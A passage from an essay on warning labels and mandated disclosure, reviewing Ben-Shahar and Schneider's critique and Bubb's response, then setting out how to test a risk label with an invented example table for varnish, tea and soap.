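Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, the law professors whom Craswell was answering, think that requiring a fuller warning when a coarse one misleads people usually makes things worse. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they found several hundred laws in three American states that require one party to give another standard information, and surveyed research on whether such rules work. They concluded that the rules regularly fail because success depends on too many unlikely steps. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it well, and readers have to notice it, understand it and use it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that information can help people but don't think compulsory standard disclosures are a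 good way to provide it.

In a later book, they argue that most people don't want to make every decision carefully. *TMI?*, Bubb's (2015) review of the book, repeats some of their evidence. The typical American mortgage comes with 49 disclosure documents, and in one study half of patients wanted their doctor to make decisions about treatment. Every new notice also takes attention from the others. They think simplifying the notices doesn't solve the problem, because the decisions themselves are complicated. The annual percentage rate on a loan, for example, leaves out whether the borrower would pay a penalty for repaying early. They also expect that politicians would keep adding to a simple notice even if it worked.

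Ryan Bubb, a law professor at New York University, finds the book persuasive about long documents meant to help people deliberate. But he points out that a disclosure can also work by prompting a quick, intuitive reaction, and that the book's main argument doesn't apply to disclosures of this kind. Chrome's redesigned warning seems to have worked this way. Bubb also thinks a general presumption against disclosure repeats the mistake of those who favour it everywhere. He wants regulators to find out which disclosures work.

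Bubb seems right, because a warning like "do not take with nitrates" doesn't require people to weigh many things at once, as loans, surgery and contracts do. In the road-salting experiments, one well-chosen number also improved decisions, at least for students who used it repeatedly. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is strongest against adding a paragraph of explanation to every warning, but it also counts against adding another coarse label to a crowded packet.

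### How to test a label

A good test uses items that people encounter in real life, including some with a high risk, some with a low risk that still carry the label, and some with no label. Their proportions should be realistic, because a label can look excellent in a test with too few trivial risks. Researchers also need to know the true risks, which are hard to estimate for many chemicals but fairly easy for a chatbot, because they can count its wrong answers.

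They then assign people at random to see the items with no labels, the proposed label, or a more detailed one. Each person estimates the risk of every item as a number, such as "1 in 1,000", because a rating from 1 to 5 wouldn't show whether someone overestimates a risk tenfold or a thousandfold. The results for the invented varnish, tea and soap might look like this.

| Product | True risk | Typical estimate, no labels | Typical estimate, yes-or-no labels |
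|---|---|---|---|
| Varnish (labelled) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Tea (labelled) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Soap (not labelled) | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

In this example, the labels make people much more accurate about the varnish and the soap but far less accurate about the tea. The researchers should calculate each person's error as well as the typical estimate.

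Next, they should measure choices, preferably with real money or real products, and measure them again some weeks later, when the label is no longer new. Suppose 1,000 people use each product and, because of the label, 300 varnish users wear a mask that removes the risk and 300 tea drinkers give up tea. The masks prevent about three cancers (300 ÷ 100), and giving up tea prevents about 0.003. Most people would consider preventing three cancers worth 300 lost cups of tea a day. But if the shop sold 100 such teas for every varnish, 30,000 people would give up their drink to prevent about 0.3 cancers, and the label would be harder to defend. The group with the more detailed label would show whether shoppers could keep their tea and still wear the masks.
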